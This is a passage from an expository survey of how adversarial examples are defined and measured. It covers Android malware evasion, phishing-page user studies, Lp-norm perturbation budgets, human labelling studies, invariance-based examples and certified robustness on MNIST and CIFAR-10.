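The brackets stand for what the object does during the test. Two programs are equivalent only with respect to the chosen tests, and a longer list might reveal a difference between them. The sandbox's blind spots are an example of this limit. A better sandbox would add tests to Υ, but no finite list could cover everything a program might do.

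The requirement of robustness to preprocessing excludes attacks that leave traces a defender could recognise or remove. Pierazzi and colleagues criticise one earlier attack on Android apps because it only added entries to the manifest, the file in which an app declares the permissions it needs. These additions don't change the app's behaviour, but a defender could find and remove unused permissions. Another attack left traces that simple tools could detect without machine learning. A third may have changed what the apps did, which might explain why so many of the altered apps failed.

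They tried to meet all four conditions with their own attack. Using a dataset of about 170,000 Android apps from 2017 and 2018, they evaded DREBIN, a well-known malware detector, and a version of it that other researchers had hardened against attack. Producing an altered app took a few minutes on average. They also argue that a limit on distance in feature space matters less for real objects, since an attacker can make large changes to the feature values as long as the app still works and looks normal.

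Calculations in feature space can still be useful. *Practical Attacks on Machine Learning* (2022), a case study of Windows malware, accepts gradient-based attacks on a detector's features as long as the attacker can then make the changes in a real file. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) says that making such changes in real traffic is especially hard in network intrusion detection, because the features are highly correlated and constrained. It adds that a real attacker can't see a deployed model's gradients and, citing Apruzzese, that there is no concrete evidence of anyone using gradients to evade intrusion detection.

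Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, argue more generally that actual attackers use simple tactics. Their argument is a good reason to doubt that attackers follow the methods in research papers, but it doesn't show that the detectors are safe. Xu and colleagues' search used only the detectors' scores, and Evans said in 2018 that the label alone was enough. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) similarly replies that an attacker without gradients could follow much the same strategy by trying random changes and keeping the best one.

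### A page that has to persuade someone

A phishing page imitates a company's website so that visitors will enter a password or other private data. The attack can succeed without anything going wrong on the victim's computer. A sandbox could show where the page sends a password, but not whether anyone would enter one.

*Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* (Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues, 2023) describes defence against phishing as two decisions. A detector decides whether to block the page, and if the page gets through, the visitor decides whether to trust it. If the visitor recognises the page as phishing and closes it, the detector's mistake does little harm.

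In image classification, people supply the correct label, such as "panda" for the altered photograph that the network gets wrong. A phishing page, however, works only if it fools people as well as the classifier. Whether the page is phishing depends on what its creator will do with the password, whatever the visitor believes. The visitor's belief can still serve as ℬ, because it is the effect that the attacker needs to preserve.

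Pages that get past detectors are common. Apruzzese and colleagues, cited by Draganovic and colleagues, found that one security company had more than 9,000 evasions in a month. Some of the pages had alterations that people could easily recognise. The website for *Real Attackers Don’t Compute Gradients* has screenshots of 100 evasive pages.

It is less clear how many of these pages got through by design. The detector that Draganovic and colleagues studied, from a company they call Sigma, compares a page's appearance with the websites of known brands. If the page looks very much like a brand's site but isn't one, the detector blocks it. If the resemblance is weak, the detector treats the page as an unknown company's site. Pages in between go to human analysts, and visitors can see them in the meantime. A clumsy imitation may therefore get through because it doesn't look enough like the original.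 OpenAI's definition requires that the attacker intended the mistake, which can't be established from a screenshot.

Making the page look less like the brand helps it get past this kind of detector but may alert the visitor. Attackers don't always face this trade-off, though, since some pages in Sigma's middle category were almost perfect copies.

Draganovic and colleagues tested how people respond to pages from this category, using pages that Sigma's analysts had confirmed were phishing. The 126 people who completed a questionnaire saw 18 screenshots of these pages and two of legitimate sites. The researchers called the questionnaire a "Website Content Perception Survey" and did not mention phishing, to avoid making participants suspicious. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that each screenshot showed a webpage of a popular brand.

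The average rating for the phishing pages was about 4, so most of them seem to have convinced most participants. An imitation of Instagram's login page averaged 4.8. A crude imitation of Netflix averaged about 3, and participants commented on its wrong logo and shoddy appearance. People who knew a brand rated its imitations slightly higher than people who didn't (4.14 compared with 3.96).

Technical knowledge helped only with some pages. On the first four phishing pages, participants who described themselves as heavily involved with IT gave an average rating of 4.46, and less involved users gave 4.56, a difference that could easily be chance. On the last ten, the averages were 3.65 and 4.10. Because everyone saw the hardest pages first and the easiest last, we can't tell whether experts were better at spotting obvious flaws or became suspicious sooner.

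The high ratings are weaker evidence of deception than they look. Participants saw screenshots without the message or link that would normally lead to the page, and nobody had to enter a password. The statement they rated is also ambiguous, since someone could agree that a picture shows a Netflix page while doubting that Netflix made it. The researchers acknowledge that the wording may be vague, but a direct question about phishing would have made people suspicious of every page. The study also had only two legitimate pages for comparison, so it is hard to know how much of the agreement reflects a general tendency to agree.

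The statistical tests probably also overstate the differences between groups, because they treat all 2,268 ratings of phishing pages as independent observations even though each participant gave 18. The contrast between pages is the result that depends least on these tests. People responded very differently to the Instagram and Netflix imitations, although the detector had put both in the same uncertain category.

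### The same typo under two references

*Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2024) compares ordinary phishing pages with adversarial ones, which evade machine-learning detectors. It reports two user studies, one for each kind of page, with 7,050 responses in total. The adversarial pages included some that the researchers had altered in the lab and some from the real web.

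| Phishing pages shown | Share recognised as phishing |
|---|---|
| Ordinary, unaltered | 51% |
| Adversarial, all kinds | 62% |
| Adversarial, from the real web | 63% |
| Adversarial, altered in the lab with typos | 85% |

Participants recognised legitimate pages about equally well in both studies (86% and 88%), so it is less likely that the second group was simply more suspicious. The alterations seem to have made the phishing pages easier to recognise, and typos had by far the largest effect. Typos were not typical, since the average for all adversarial pages was 62% and the lab alterations without typos must have averaged less than that.

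Suppose adding typos to a phishing page gets it past a detector that blocked the original. If ℬ is what the page does with a password, the typos don't change ℬ, because the form still sends the password to the attacker. The altered page therefore meets the reference definition. If ℬ is whether the page persuades its reader, the typos destroy much of what the attacker needed to preserve. Most people now recognise the page as phishing, so the attack fails on them even though the detector lets it through.

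Persuasion is also a matter of degree, so someone has to decide how persuasive an altered page must be to count as an attack. Suppose 1,000 people follow a link to the page. At the rates in the table, the original would deceive about 490 of them if they could see it, but the detector blocks it. The version with typos gets through and deceives about 150. A definition that requires the altered page to be as convincing as the original would exclude this attack, even though it gains the attacker about 150 potential victims. These figures are only illustrative, because failing to recognise a page in a study is not the same as entering a password on it.

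Visible flaws matter less in a malicious PDF, because the exploit can run as soon as the reader software opens the file. A person who opened the 68-page variant might wonder about the extra pages, but by then the computer could already be downloading the malware.

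## Can a measured distance stand in for human judgement?

Xu and colleagues could check an altered PDF by opening it in a sandbox. For an altered photograph of a panda, f* is the label people would give it, but image researchers mostly rely on the proximity assumption instead of asking people.

### Why researchers measure instead of asking

Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, paid people $1 each to label 25 small images, which took about six minutes. Adversarial training would need far more labels than a study of that kind can collect. Tramèr and colleagues trained some of their MNIST networks for ten passes through the 60,000-digit training set, and the program altered the digits afresh on each pass. At Sharif and colleagues' rate, labelling those 600,000 images once each would cost $24,000 and take 2,400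 hours. Training would also have to pause until the labels came in.

A computer can calculate a norm almost instantly and work out how a slight change to any pixel affects it, which lets it search for the most damaging change within the budget. It can't do that with a person's answers. The forum post *Why study perturbative adversarial attacks ?* speculates that this kind of research became popular partly because one short equation defines the problem and researchers don't need to know anything about the subject of the images.

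Goodfellow points out that some norms are better than others for copying a label to nearby images. In one of his examples, a handwritten 3 and a 7 differ in only 63 pixels, and their ℓ2 distance is 4.86. Fading the 3 by moving all 784 pixels 0.3 towards grey puts it 8.4 away from the original in ℓ2, further than the 7, although anyone can still read it. In ℓ∞ the faded 3 is closer, at a distance of 0.3 compared with 1 for the 7. Most work used ℓ∞ when Goodfellow was writing, though he adds that ℓ0 and ℓ1 can work better in other cases.

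A common ℓ∞ budget for colour images is 8/255, or about 0.031. Image files usually store each red, green and blue value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so an attacker may change each value by up to 8. On the panda photograph, the attacker could add a faint speckle over the whole picture but not a black patch on the white of the animal's face.

A limit on distance also makes proofs possible. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and if each can change by up to 8/255, the image has up to 17^3,072 versions. That is too many to test, but a proof can sometimes cover them all at once. Tramèr and colleagues describe an MNIST network proven to keep the correct label for 87% of test digits under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. The proof counts the original digit's label as correct even after the change, but people no longer gave that label to some of the altered digits.

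Most networks have no such proof, so researchers attack them and report how many images the networks still classify correctly. RobustBench, a public benchmark of robust image classifiers, does this for CIFAR-10 with a standard set of attacks and a perturbation budget of 8/255. Its documentation lists a 2019 model at 59.53% robust accuracy. CodeSOTA's *Adversarial Robustness*, an independent tracker of benchmark results, lists a 2023 model at 71.1%. The tracker has only three entries, of which this is the highest, so a newer model may well have scored higher.

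For comparison, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, trained an ordinary network that correctly labelled 93.8% of unaltered CIFAR-10 test images but none when attacks could change each colour value by up to 0.031. Models have improved since then, but one with 71.1% accuracy under attack still mislabels almost three images in ten when no colour value has moved by more than eight steps.

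Such scores are only upper bounds on robustness. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, count 18 proposed defences that later work found less robust than first reported. They note that calculating a network's exact robustness is NP-hard in general, so no known method stays fast as the problem grows.

### What the budget leaves out

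Evans listed three problems with the distance definition, one of which is that every model with boundaries has adversarial examples. A classifier that uses at least two labels must switch between them somewhere, and a tiny change can move an image near that boundary across it. Training can move the boundary but can't remove it unless the classifier gives everything the same label.

This shows that such images exist, but not that any of the test images are among them. Evans suspected that they are. He said that real inputs have thousands of dimensions and every sample lies close to all the classes, unlike in a two-dimensional drawing of a classifier, which shows a few samples near the boundaries.

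Evans also objected that the definition gives equal weight to all adversarial examples. He showed results for an attack that could learn about a CIFAR-10 network only by sending it images. For the easiest airplane pictures, the attack needed between about 10,000 and 14,000 attempts to get the label "frog". For the hardest, it failed after 256,000. Robust accuracy records only whether an attack succeeded within the budget, so an image that takes 10,000 attempts and one that takes 200,000 count as the same failure. An attacker who can choose the starting image would pick an easy one. Robust accuracy also counts mistaking a panda for a gibbon, which is unlikely to hurt anyone, the same as missing a stop sign, which could.

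His remaining objection was that the budget is a very unnatural limit on the attacker. Gilmer and colleagues, including Goodfellow, made the same criticism in detail two months later and sorted attackers by what each is free to submit.

| Constraint | What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | a given input, with changes that no person can detect | no compelling case found |
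| Content-preserving perturbation | a given input, changed in any way that keeps its content | an illegal stream of a pay-per-view boxing match |
| Non-suspicious input | anything that looks or sounds genuine to a person | a voicemail that gives a voice assistant a hidden command |
| Content-constrained input | anything that carries the required content or function | email spam, or malware that still works |
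| Unconstrained input | anything at all | unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

People who watch an illegal boxing stream want it to get past the copyright filter, so they put up with cropping or a large border. The streamer has to preserve the fight, which is a condition on ℬ, but has no reason to keep pixel values close to the broadcast's. A spammer may not start from an existing message, and then there is no original to measure a distance from.

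The distance definition comes closest to the top row of the table, the only row for which Gilmer and colleagues could not find a convincing example. Attackers may prefer a change that is hard to see, because it gives them deniability or takes longer to discover. But if an invisible change doesn't work, they can try a visible one. Someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can put a bag over it or knock it down without any knowledge of machine learning.

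An attacker may not need to change any inputs, and can instead submit ordinary ones until the classifier makes a mistake. Gilmer and colleagues call this the test set attack. Many defences against small changes make it easier because they lower accuracy on ordinary images. Whether such a defence is worthwhile depends on how common attacks are. In one comparison that Gilmer and colleagues reproduce, a defended model beat an undefended one only if at least 7.1% of inputs came from an attacker who kept changes within the distance limit.

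Goodfellow disagreed with his co-authors about how much one can infer about security from accuracy on the usual test set, and he still defended work on small changes as basic research. The group as a whole says the norm problem was meant to be easy to evaluate, and that they hoped its solutions would carry over to harder problems. By 2018 they saw little sign of that. The best defences had been trained directly for the norm and did not seem to resist other kinds of change.

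### Close images and matching labels

Even a researcher who accepts the budget as a limit on the attacker needs to know how well it matches people's labels. People might give different labels to two images that are a small distance apart, or the same label to images that are far apart. Sharif and colleagues examined both possibilities.

Earlier work on small rotations and shifts gives evidence that two images can show the same thing and still be far apart in measured distance. A slightly rotated picture of a dog still shows the same dog, but the network called it a cat. In that picture and a similar one of a horse, at least 3,010 of the 3,072 colour values had changed, and at least one had moved by 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1. Any ordinary limit on the size of a change would exclude these images.

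Gilmer and colleagues found the same problem with MNIST. They altered only the background of each image, leaving the digit easy to read. The network that was then the best defence at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 misclassified every altered image. A larger budget wouldn't solve this, because a budget large enough to include these images would also include images of other digits.

Sharif and colleagues ran three online studies, with 399 participants in total, to test whether a small distance guarantees the same label. Each participant chose the best of ten labels for images of one kind: unaltered, altered to fool a network, or altered to fool both the network and people. The two altered sets were about equally far from the originals.

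| Norm and images | Typical change | Unaltered | Altered to fool the network | Altered to fool people too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0, MNIST | 4–5% of pixels | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| ℓ2, CIFAR-10 | 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| ℓ∞, CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The percentages show how often participants chose the original label. In each study, participants gave very different answers for two sets of images at roughly the same distance, so an experimenter can't determine from the distance alone whether f* has changed.

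The digits are the clearest case. A member of the team edited them by hand, changing about 35 pixels on average. Participants evidently saw a different digit afterwards, since they chose the original only 3% of the time, well below the 10% expected from guessing, and were confident in their answers.

The CIFAR-10 results are harder to interpret. Accuracy stayed above chance, and average confidence fell from more than 4 out of 5 to about 3. Participants had to pick one of the ten labels, so they couldn't report that an image was unreadable. Many of the images may have become blurs, which Tramèr and colleagues would label ⊥, rather than clear pictures of something else.

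The limits were also large. An ℓ∞ change of 0.1 is more than three times 8/255, and people's accuracy fell from 91% to 79% even on images that weren't meant to mislead them. The ℓ2 limit of 6 is larger still, since a change within 8/255 on a CIFAR-10 image has an ℓ2 size of at most about 1.7. Sharif and colleagues acknowledge that people might be impossible to fool at lower limits, and add that attacks might then fail to fool the network too.

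Their studies are strong evidence that a norm doesn't measure similarity as people see it, but weak evidence about the particular budget in RobustBench. They also don't claim that published adversarial examples look different from their originals. An attack program searches for changes that affect the network, and most of those may not change the labels people give.

### How far apart are the classes?

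If a small allowed change could turn a cat picture into a dog picture, no classifier could correctly label every changed version of both. Some researchers had suggested that such closeness between classes inevitably makes robust classifiers less accurate. Yang and colleagues tested this idea by measuring the ℓ∞ distance from each training image to the nearest one with a different label.

| Dataset | Usual budget | Smallest distance between classes | Distance ÷ budget |
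|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | about 7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | about 7 |
| SVHN (photographs of house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 | about 3 |
| Restricted ImageNet (some of ImageNet's classes) | 0.005 | 0.180 | 36 |

They left out a handful of exceptions, such as duplicate pictures with conflicting labels and very noisy images. In every dataset, the remaining distance is more than twice the budget, so the budgets around two images with different labels never overlap. (Some MNIST work uses a budget of 0.4, for which this no longer holds.)

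Yang and colleagues then prove that a suitable classifier exists whenever different classes are at least 2r apart. The classifier measures the distance from the input to the nearest member of each class and chooses the class with the smallest distance. An unaltered cat picture is at distance 0 from the cat class and at least 2r from every other class. After a change of up to r, the picture is still at most r from the cat class and at least r from the others. "Cat" therefore remains the nearest class, though it can tie with another if the change is exactly r.

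This answers part of Evans's first objection. The classifier still has boundaries, but they can run through the gaps between classes, farther than the budget from any test image. *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness* (2022) likewise presents the result as a counterargument to the claim that robustness and accuracy must conflict.

The result is weaker evidence about whether people's labels stay the same, because Yang and colleagues measured distances between images in the datasets, while f* covers every image a person could label. They note that some dogs may look like cats, but that such pictures mostly don't appear in these clean collections.

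Their minimum distance of 0.212 between differently labelled CIFAR-10 training images means that a classifier could keep every original label on those images under any change of up to 0.1, which is less than half that distance. Sharif and colleagues used the same limit for images designed to mislead people, and their participants chose the original label only 36% of the time. A classifier can therefore have perfect robust accuracy at that limit and still disagree with people about many of the altered images. Neither paper tested whether people keep the original label everywhere within 8/255.

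The proof also assumes that the location of every member of each class is known, but a trained network has to estimate this from examples. Yang and colleagues adversarially trained one network that resisted attack on about 93% of its CIFAR-10 training images but only 43.5% of the test images. They attribute such gaps to current training methods. Adding dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, raised the best test result from 48.6% to 52.3%.

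### A distance that always agreed with people

Tramèr and colleagues asked what a perfect replacement for these norms would have to do. They call a distance aligned with f* if, for any image, every image with the same label is nearer to it than every image with a different label. For a handwritten 3, every other 3, however faint, tilted or badly drawn, would have to be nearer than any 5.

They prove in Lemma 4 that constructing such a distance is as hard as constructing a classifier that always agrees with f*. The proof has two short parts.

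Suppose someone has an aligned distance for digits. They keep one labelled example of each digit from 0 to 9, plus one unreadable scribble for ⊥. To label a new image, they measure its distance to all eleven examples and copy the label of the nearest. If the new image is a 3, only the stored 3 shares its label, so alignment guarantees that the stored 3 is nearest. The same reasoning works for every other label, so this nearest-neighbour classifier would label every possible image as people do.

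In the other direction, anyone with a perfect classifier can construct an aligned distance. They can define the distance between two images as 0 if the classifier gives them the same label and 1 if it doesn't, so that images with the same label are always nearer than images with different labels.

Anyone who had an aligned distance could use it to build a classifier that makes no mistakes, and so has no adversarial examples. Finding such a distance is therefore no easier than solving the problem of adversarial examples.

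The lemma still allows a more modest use of norms. Alignment has to hold for every image at every distance, whereas the proximity assumption requires only that labels stay the same within ε of the seeds. A misaligned norm can satisfy that assumption if ε is small enough, but many images with the same label then fall outside the budget. Tramèr and colleagues illustrate this with a photograph of a goldfinch. Replacing the bird with a pineapple changes the image by 19 in ℓ2, and so does adding random noise that is hard to see, so any ℓ2 budget that includes the noisy goldfinch also includes the pineapple.

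### Distances built to match perception

Some measures are designed to match human perception more closely than a norm does. One is structural similarity (SSIM), developed to judge image quality, which gives identical images a score of 1 and less similar images lower scores. Sharif and colleagues found that SSIM can give similar images low scores and different images high ones. A slightly rotated picture of a horse scored only 0.36 against the original. In another test, pictures of two different animals scored 0.89, while one of those pictures scored 0.77 against a noisy copy of itself. SSIM thus rated the different animal as more similar than the noisy copy, which a measure aligned with human judgement must not do.

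A program can also use a learned distance, comparing the two images in the feature space of a trained network instead of comparing their pixels. This may match people's judgements much better than ℓ2 does, especially if the training includes their ratings of similarity. But adversarial examples are evidence against relying on it completely, because feature distance failed to approximate perceptual distance for the panda picture in Goodfellow's 2014 paper. Sharif and colleagues quote that paper, which calls adversarial examples "particularly disappointing" because computer vision often used feature distance as this kind of approximation.

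By Lemma 4, a learned distance that made no such errors would amount to a perfect classifier. A distance that does make errors can still be a useful approximation, but an attack that searches within the distance limit may find pictures it gets wrong. Good average agreement with people on ordinary pictures doesn't show how accurate the distance is on the pictures an attack finds.

Combining several measures doesn't automatically help. An experimenter who accepts an altered image when either its norm or its SSIM score looks acceptable will accept every misleading image that passes one of the two tests. Requiring the image to pass both tests excludes every harmless rotation that fails either one. A separate limit for each image might work better, but setting it could require asking people about each image. Sharif and colleagues recommend using studies with people alongside any measure of similarity.

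### Stand-ins outside images

Researchers also use norms for data that nobody looks at. *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints* *(2021)* observes that the limit norms place on the attacker there is somewhat arbitrary. For network traffic, it adds limits based on recorded behaviour. If a class of traffic has been recorded only within a certain range of packet rates, an altered example must stay in that range. This makes the example more plausible, but traffic with a familiar packet rate may still no longer do what the attacker needs.

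In text, a limit on the number of changed words has a similar weakness to an ℓ0 budget. Removing the single word "not" from "The doctor did not recommend surgery" reverses its meaning. A paraphrase can also keep the meaning of a sentence while changing nearly every word. Requiring each new word to be similar to the old one helps only if the measure of similarity captures meaning. "Hot" and "cold" appear in similar contexts, so a program that learns word similarity from context may rate them as close. Human readers therefore have to check whether the altered text still has the same meaning.

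Tests of chat models often replace f* with another model that judges whether an answer is harmful. This method doesn't use a distance, but the judge is itself a classifier and makes errors. If it wrongly marked 5% of refusals as harmful, a chat model that refused every dangerous request would appear to fail 5% of the time, and only people who read the answers could tell that the errors were the judge's.

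## What if the change alters the human label and the classifier misses it?

Tramèr and colleagues changed 20 pixels of a handwritten 3, and people then read it as a 5, but some networks still labelled it a 3. Finding invariance-based examples like this one requires looking for changes in f* instead of changes in f.

### From unlimited changes to small ones

The idea first appeared without a limit on the size of the change. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, built an ImageNet network that can also run backwards, from its internal description of a picture to the picture itself. In that description, 1,000 numbers determine the label and a much larger set has no effect on it. They combined the 1,000 numbers from one photograph with the remaining numbers from another, then ran the network backwards. The result looked like the second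 photograph, but the network gave it exactly the same probabilities for all 1,000 classes as the first. They got nearly the same effect by searching for such pictures on an ordinary network, so the reversible design doesn't explain it.

With no limit on distance, the kind of failure depends on which image is the seed, as it did with the wooden horse. If the first photograph is the seed, people's label has changed and the network's hasn't. If the second is the seed, the reverse is true. Tramèr and colleagues also point out that the attack is trivial without a limit, because any unaltered digit that the classifier mistakes for an 8 would count as an attack on a picture of an 8. They therefore require x' to lie within ε of the seed, as the distance definition does.

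*Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) shows how ignoring part of the input can lead a classifier to both kinds of failure. In the paper's example, every point x lies on one of two spheres in 500 dimensions, with the same centre and radii of 1 and 1.3, and f*(x) is the sphere that x is on. The classifier estimates a point's distance from the centre but ignores 10 of its 500 coordinates, and it labels nearly all test points correctly.

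An attacker can start on the inner sphere and change only the ignored coordinates until the point is 1.3 from the centre. The point is now on the outer sphere, but the classifier still labels it "inner". The attacker can also start on the outer sphere, shrink the coordinates that the classifier uses and enlarge the others so that the point stays on the outer sphere. The classifier's label then changes to "inner". A test for only one kind of failure would find nothing wrong on one of the spheres.

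### The trade-off around ε*

For a seed x, let ε*(x) be the size of the smallest change that makes people read a different label:

ε*(x) = min ‖Δ‖ such that f*(x + Δ) is neither f*(x) nor ⊥.

Now suppose that training makes the classifier give one label to everything within ε of x.

If ε is smaller than ε*(x), people give every image within ε of x the same label as x, so the classifier can't make invariance-based errors on those images. But norms don't match human judgement, and Lemma 4 suggests that we are unlikely to find a distance that does. Some images that people label the same as x are therefore further from x than ε*(x). The training doesn't cover those images, so the classifier may still misclassify them.

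If ε is larger than ε*(x), the classifier labels more of those images correctly. But the budget then also includes an image that people label differently from the seed, and the classifier has to give it the seed's label.

The goldfinch photograph from Tramèr and colleagues shows the trade-off. An ℓ2 budget below 19 excludes the goldfinch image with random noise added, but a budget of 19 or more also includes the pineapple.

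The trade-off applies to training that requires the same label for every input within a fixed distance of an example. A classifier that always agreed with people would keep its label when the noise is added and change it for the pineapple. A classifier that labels every picture "goldfinch" is perfectly robust in the usual sense, since no change to a picture can alter its label.

### Asking people to read the altered digits

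To find out how often this happens, Tramèr and colleagues wrote a program that searches for small changes to an image that alter its human label, f*. For each test digit, the program finds the closest match among training digits with a different label, trying slight rotations, shifts and changes of size. The ℓ0 version copies only the groups of pixels that seem necessary to change the digit. The ℓ∞ version moves every pixel towards the other digit as far as the limit allows. The program doesn't use a classifier, so the team could test many networks with one set of human labels.

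The researchers altered 100 test digits for each norm and budget. One researcher also edited 50 digits by hand, using software that kept the changes within the budget. Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of which were unaltered. A change counted as successful if at least 70% of the people who saw the digit gave it the same new label.

| Change | Digits with a new human label |
|---|---|
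| None | 0% |
| ℓ0, automated (about 26 pixels on average when successful) | 55% |
| ℓ∞, ε = 0.3, automated | 21% |
| ℓ∞, ε = 0.3, handmade | 26% |
| ℓ∞, ε = 0.4, automated | 37% |
| ℓ∞, ε = 0.4, handmade | 88% |

The 55% doesn't quite fit the 70% rule. The paper also reports that people agreed on the original label for 34 of the ℓ0 images and reached no consensus on 18, which leaves only 48 of the 100. Jacobsen and colleagues' 2019 paper describes what appears to be the same test and gives 48 for ℓ0, and 14 instead of 21 for ℓ∞ at 0.3. The higher figures may include images where the new label was only the most common answer.

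The gap between 37% and 88% at the same budget suggests that the program misses many changes that a person can find, so its success rates probably understate how many digits can be edited within the budget to change their human label.

### Which networks missed the change?

Tramèr and colleagues next ran several networks on the digits whose human label had changed (21 digits at ε = 0.3). The table lists each network's agreement with people on those digits alongside its ordinary robust accuracy.

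| Network | Robust accuracy at 0.3 | Agreement with people on the 21 digits |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0% | 33% |
| ABS | 8% | 14% |
| Binary-ABS | 77% | 0% |
| Adversarially trained at ε = 0.3 | 92% | 0% |

Binary-ABS, a version of the ABS defence designed for MNIST, relies on rounding each pixel to black or white. Most MNIST pixels are already close to 0 or 1. A change of up to 0.4 leaves a black pixel at 0.4 or below and a white pixel at 0.6 or above, so both round back to their original colours. Rounding therefore removes almost any noise within that limit, but it also removes a grey stroke that turns a 1 into a 4 for a human reader.

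The undefended network's 33% is seven correct answers out of only 21 digits. The comparison also depends on which undefended network is used. The 2019 paper's undefended network matched the human labels on 54% of the successful ℓ0 images, slightly less often than two of the defended networks. The 2020 paper's undefended network matched them on 80%, much more often than any of the defended networks.

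The team got better evidence by training networks of the same design with ℓ∞ budgets from 0 to 0.4. The larger the training budget, the less often the network agreed with people on the altered digits. Even networks that resisted only changes below 0.1 did worse than an undefended one.

Adversarial training can also make a network worse at handling label-changing edits larger than its training budget, although its protection doesn't extend that far. A network trained at 0.3 kept the original label for 92% of digits under attacks of that size, but only 7% under attacks of 0.4. Yet a network trained at 0.2 was worse than an undefended one on label-changing edits of 0.3 and above. Choosing a budget safely below ε* therefore doesn't avoid the problem, a result that the argument about ε* alone wouldn't have predicted.

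### A valid certificate for the wrong label

The MNIST network with a proven robust accuracy of 87% comes from work by Zhang and colleagues. Their proof establishes that, for 87% of test digits x with label y,

f(x') = y for every x' with ‖x' − x‖∞ ≤ 0.4.

Tramèr and colleagues ran this network on their 100 automatically generated images at ε = 0.4. It gave the original label for 96% of them but agreed with people's labels on only 60% (the paper gives 63% elsewhere). On the 50 handmade images, it agreed with people 12% of the time, about as often as guessing would.

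These figures mostly reflect how often the human label changed. It changed for 37% of the automated images and 88% of the handmade ones, so a network that repeated the original label would have agreed with people on 63% of the automated images and 12% of the handmade ones.

The proof is still correct, because it concerns only y, the seed's label. If someone can turn a certified 3 into a 5 by changing each pixel by at most 0.4, the proof guarantees that the network will label the 5 as a 3.

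The 12% is the fairer figure to compare with 87%, because robust accuracy depends on the strongest attack available. It is still a rough estimate because one person edited all 50 digits.

### Why ordinary accuracy doesn't reveal the problem

All these networks scored 99% on unaltered digits. MNIST digits are centred, straightened and almost purely black and white, and Tramèr and colleagues suspect that even unlimited MNIST data might not include the images their attack produces. A network can therefore rely on a feature that works throughout the dataset but has little to do with how people read digits. For example, the number of pixels brighter than one half is a fairly good sign of an 8 in MNIST, and changing pixels by up to 0.4 barely affects that number.

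They prove that such a feature can mislead the usual score with a small model. Each input belongs to a class z, which is +1 or −1, and two of its features matter here:

- x₁ = z/2, and people label the input by the sign of x₁.
- x₂ is +1 or −1. In the world at large it matches z only slightly more than half the time, but in the tidied dataset it matches almost always, say 99.5% of the time.

A classifier that uses only the sign of x₂ is about 99.5% accurate on the dataset. No change smaller than 1 can flip that sign, so its robust accuracy at ε = 0.99 is also about 99.5%. But x₁ is only 0.5 from zero, and a change to x₁ of more than 0.5 can reverse the human label, so at ε = 0.99 an attacker can make the classifier disagree with people on every input.

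One remedy is to make the misleading feature unreliable during training. Tramèr and colleagues tried this by rotating and shifting digits before adding the usual adversarial noise. The resulting networks agreed with people more often on the altered digits, but those trained with a high limit on the noise still did worse than an undefended network.

In 2018, Jacobsen and colleagues blamed the standard training loss for classifiers missing such changes. The loss rewards a network for finding enough evidence to predict the label, but not for using all the evidence that people would. They proposed an additional loss that penalises the network if the unused part of its description of the input still contains information about the label.

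### Does this happen with photographs?

Tramèr and colleagues chose MNIST because it was the only image task on which networks could resist fairly large changes. They expected the same trade-off to appear in photographs once networks became robust enough, and cited a case where a change of 16/255 made a cat look like a shower curtain.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues found evidence of this at the standard CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024). They trained a network with 73.71% robust accuracy, a record at the time. Attacks succeeded on the other 2,629 test images, and the team tested whether people could still recognise what those images showed. Three team members labelled the altered images and then the originals. GPT-4 also labelled the altered images.

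An altered image counted as valid if at least two of the four human labellers gave it the original label, or if one did with high confidence. By this rule, 727 of the 2,629 images were invalid. Most of these were too unclear to identify, but 39%, or about 280, were "deceptive", meaning that the network and most of the labellers gave the same new label.

The deceptive images aren't invariance-based examples, because the network's label changed along with people's. Since f and f* agree on them, they count as errors only on the benchmark. *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (2025) makes the related theoretical point that the standard robust error is only an upper bound on vulnerability to changes that preserve the true label.

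These images still matter for the trade-off because each lies within 8/255 of its original. A network with perfect robust accuracy would have to give all 280 the labels of their originals, so it would disagree with most of the people who labelled the changed images. At the standard budget, a network can gain the last few points of robust accuracy only by making invariance-based errors.

Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that people would score 90.46% on the whole attacked test set. They assume that people would correctly label all 7,371 images on which the network resisted attack, so the true figure could be lower. The attacks were also designed to fool the network, and changes designed to mislead people might reduce human accuracy further. They also forecast a limit near 90% for networks, even with unlimited computing power. The agreement is suggestive, but labels from three members of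 the research team are weak evidence for a human limit.

They propose removing the invalid images from the benchmark, which raises their network's score to 79.49%. This makes the score fairer to that network, but an attack on another network would produce different altered images, and people would have to check those too.

Later evidence is mixed. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) reports that successful attacks within 8/255 on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, "not infrequently" affected human perception in the same way. A lecture audience had earlier agreed with the attacker's intended labels, but those images had larger changes and the audience chose from a short list.

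People were much more accurate with the geometric masks in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025). Six participants labelled masked photographs from ten easily distinguished classes, and their accuracy stayed above 93% at every difficulty level. Whether people's labels change therefore depends on the kind of attack as well as its strength.

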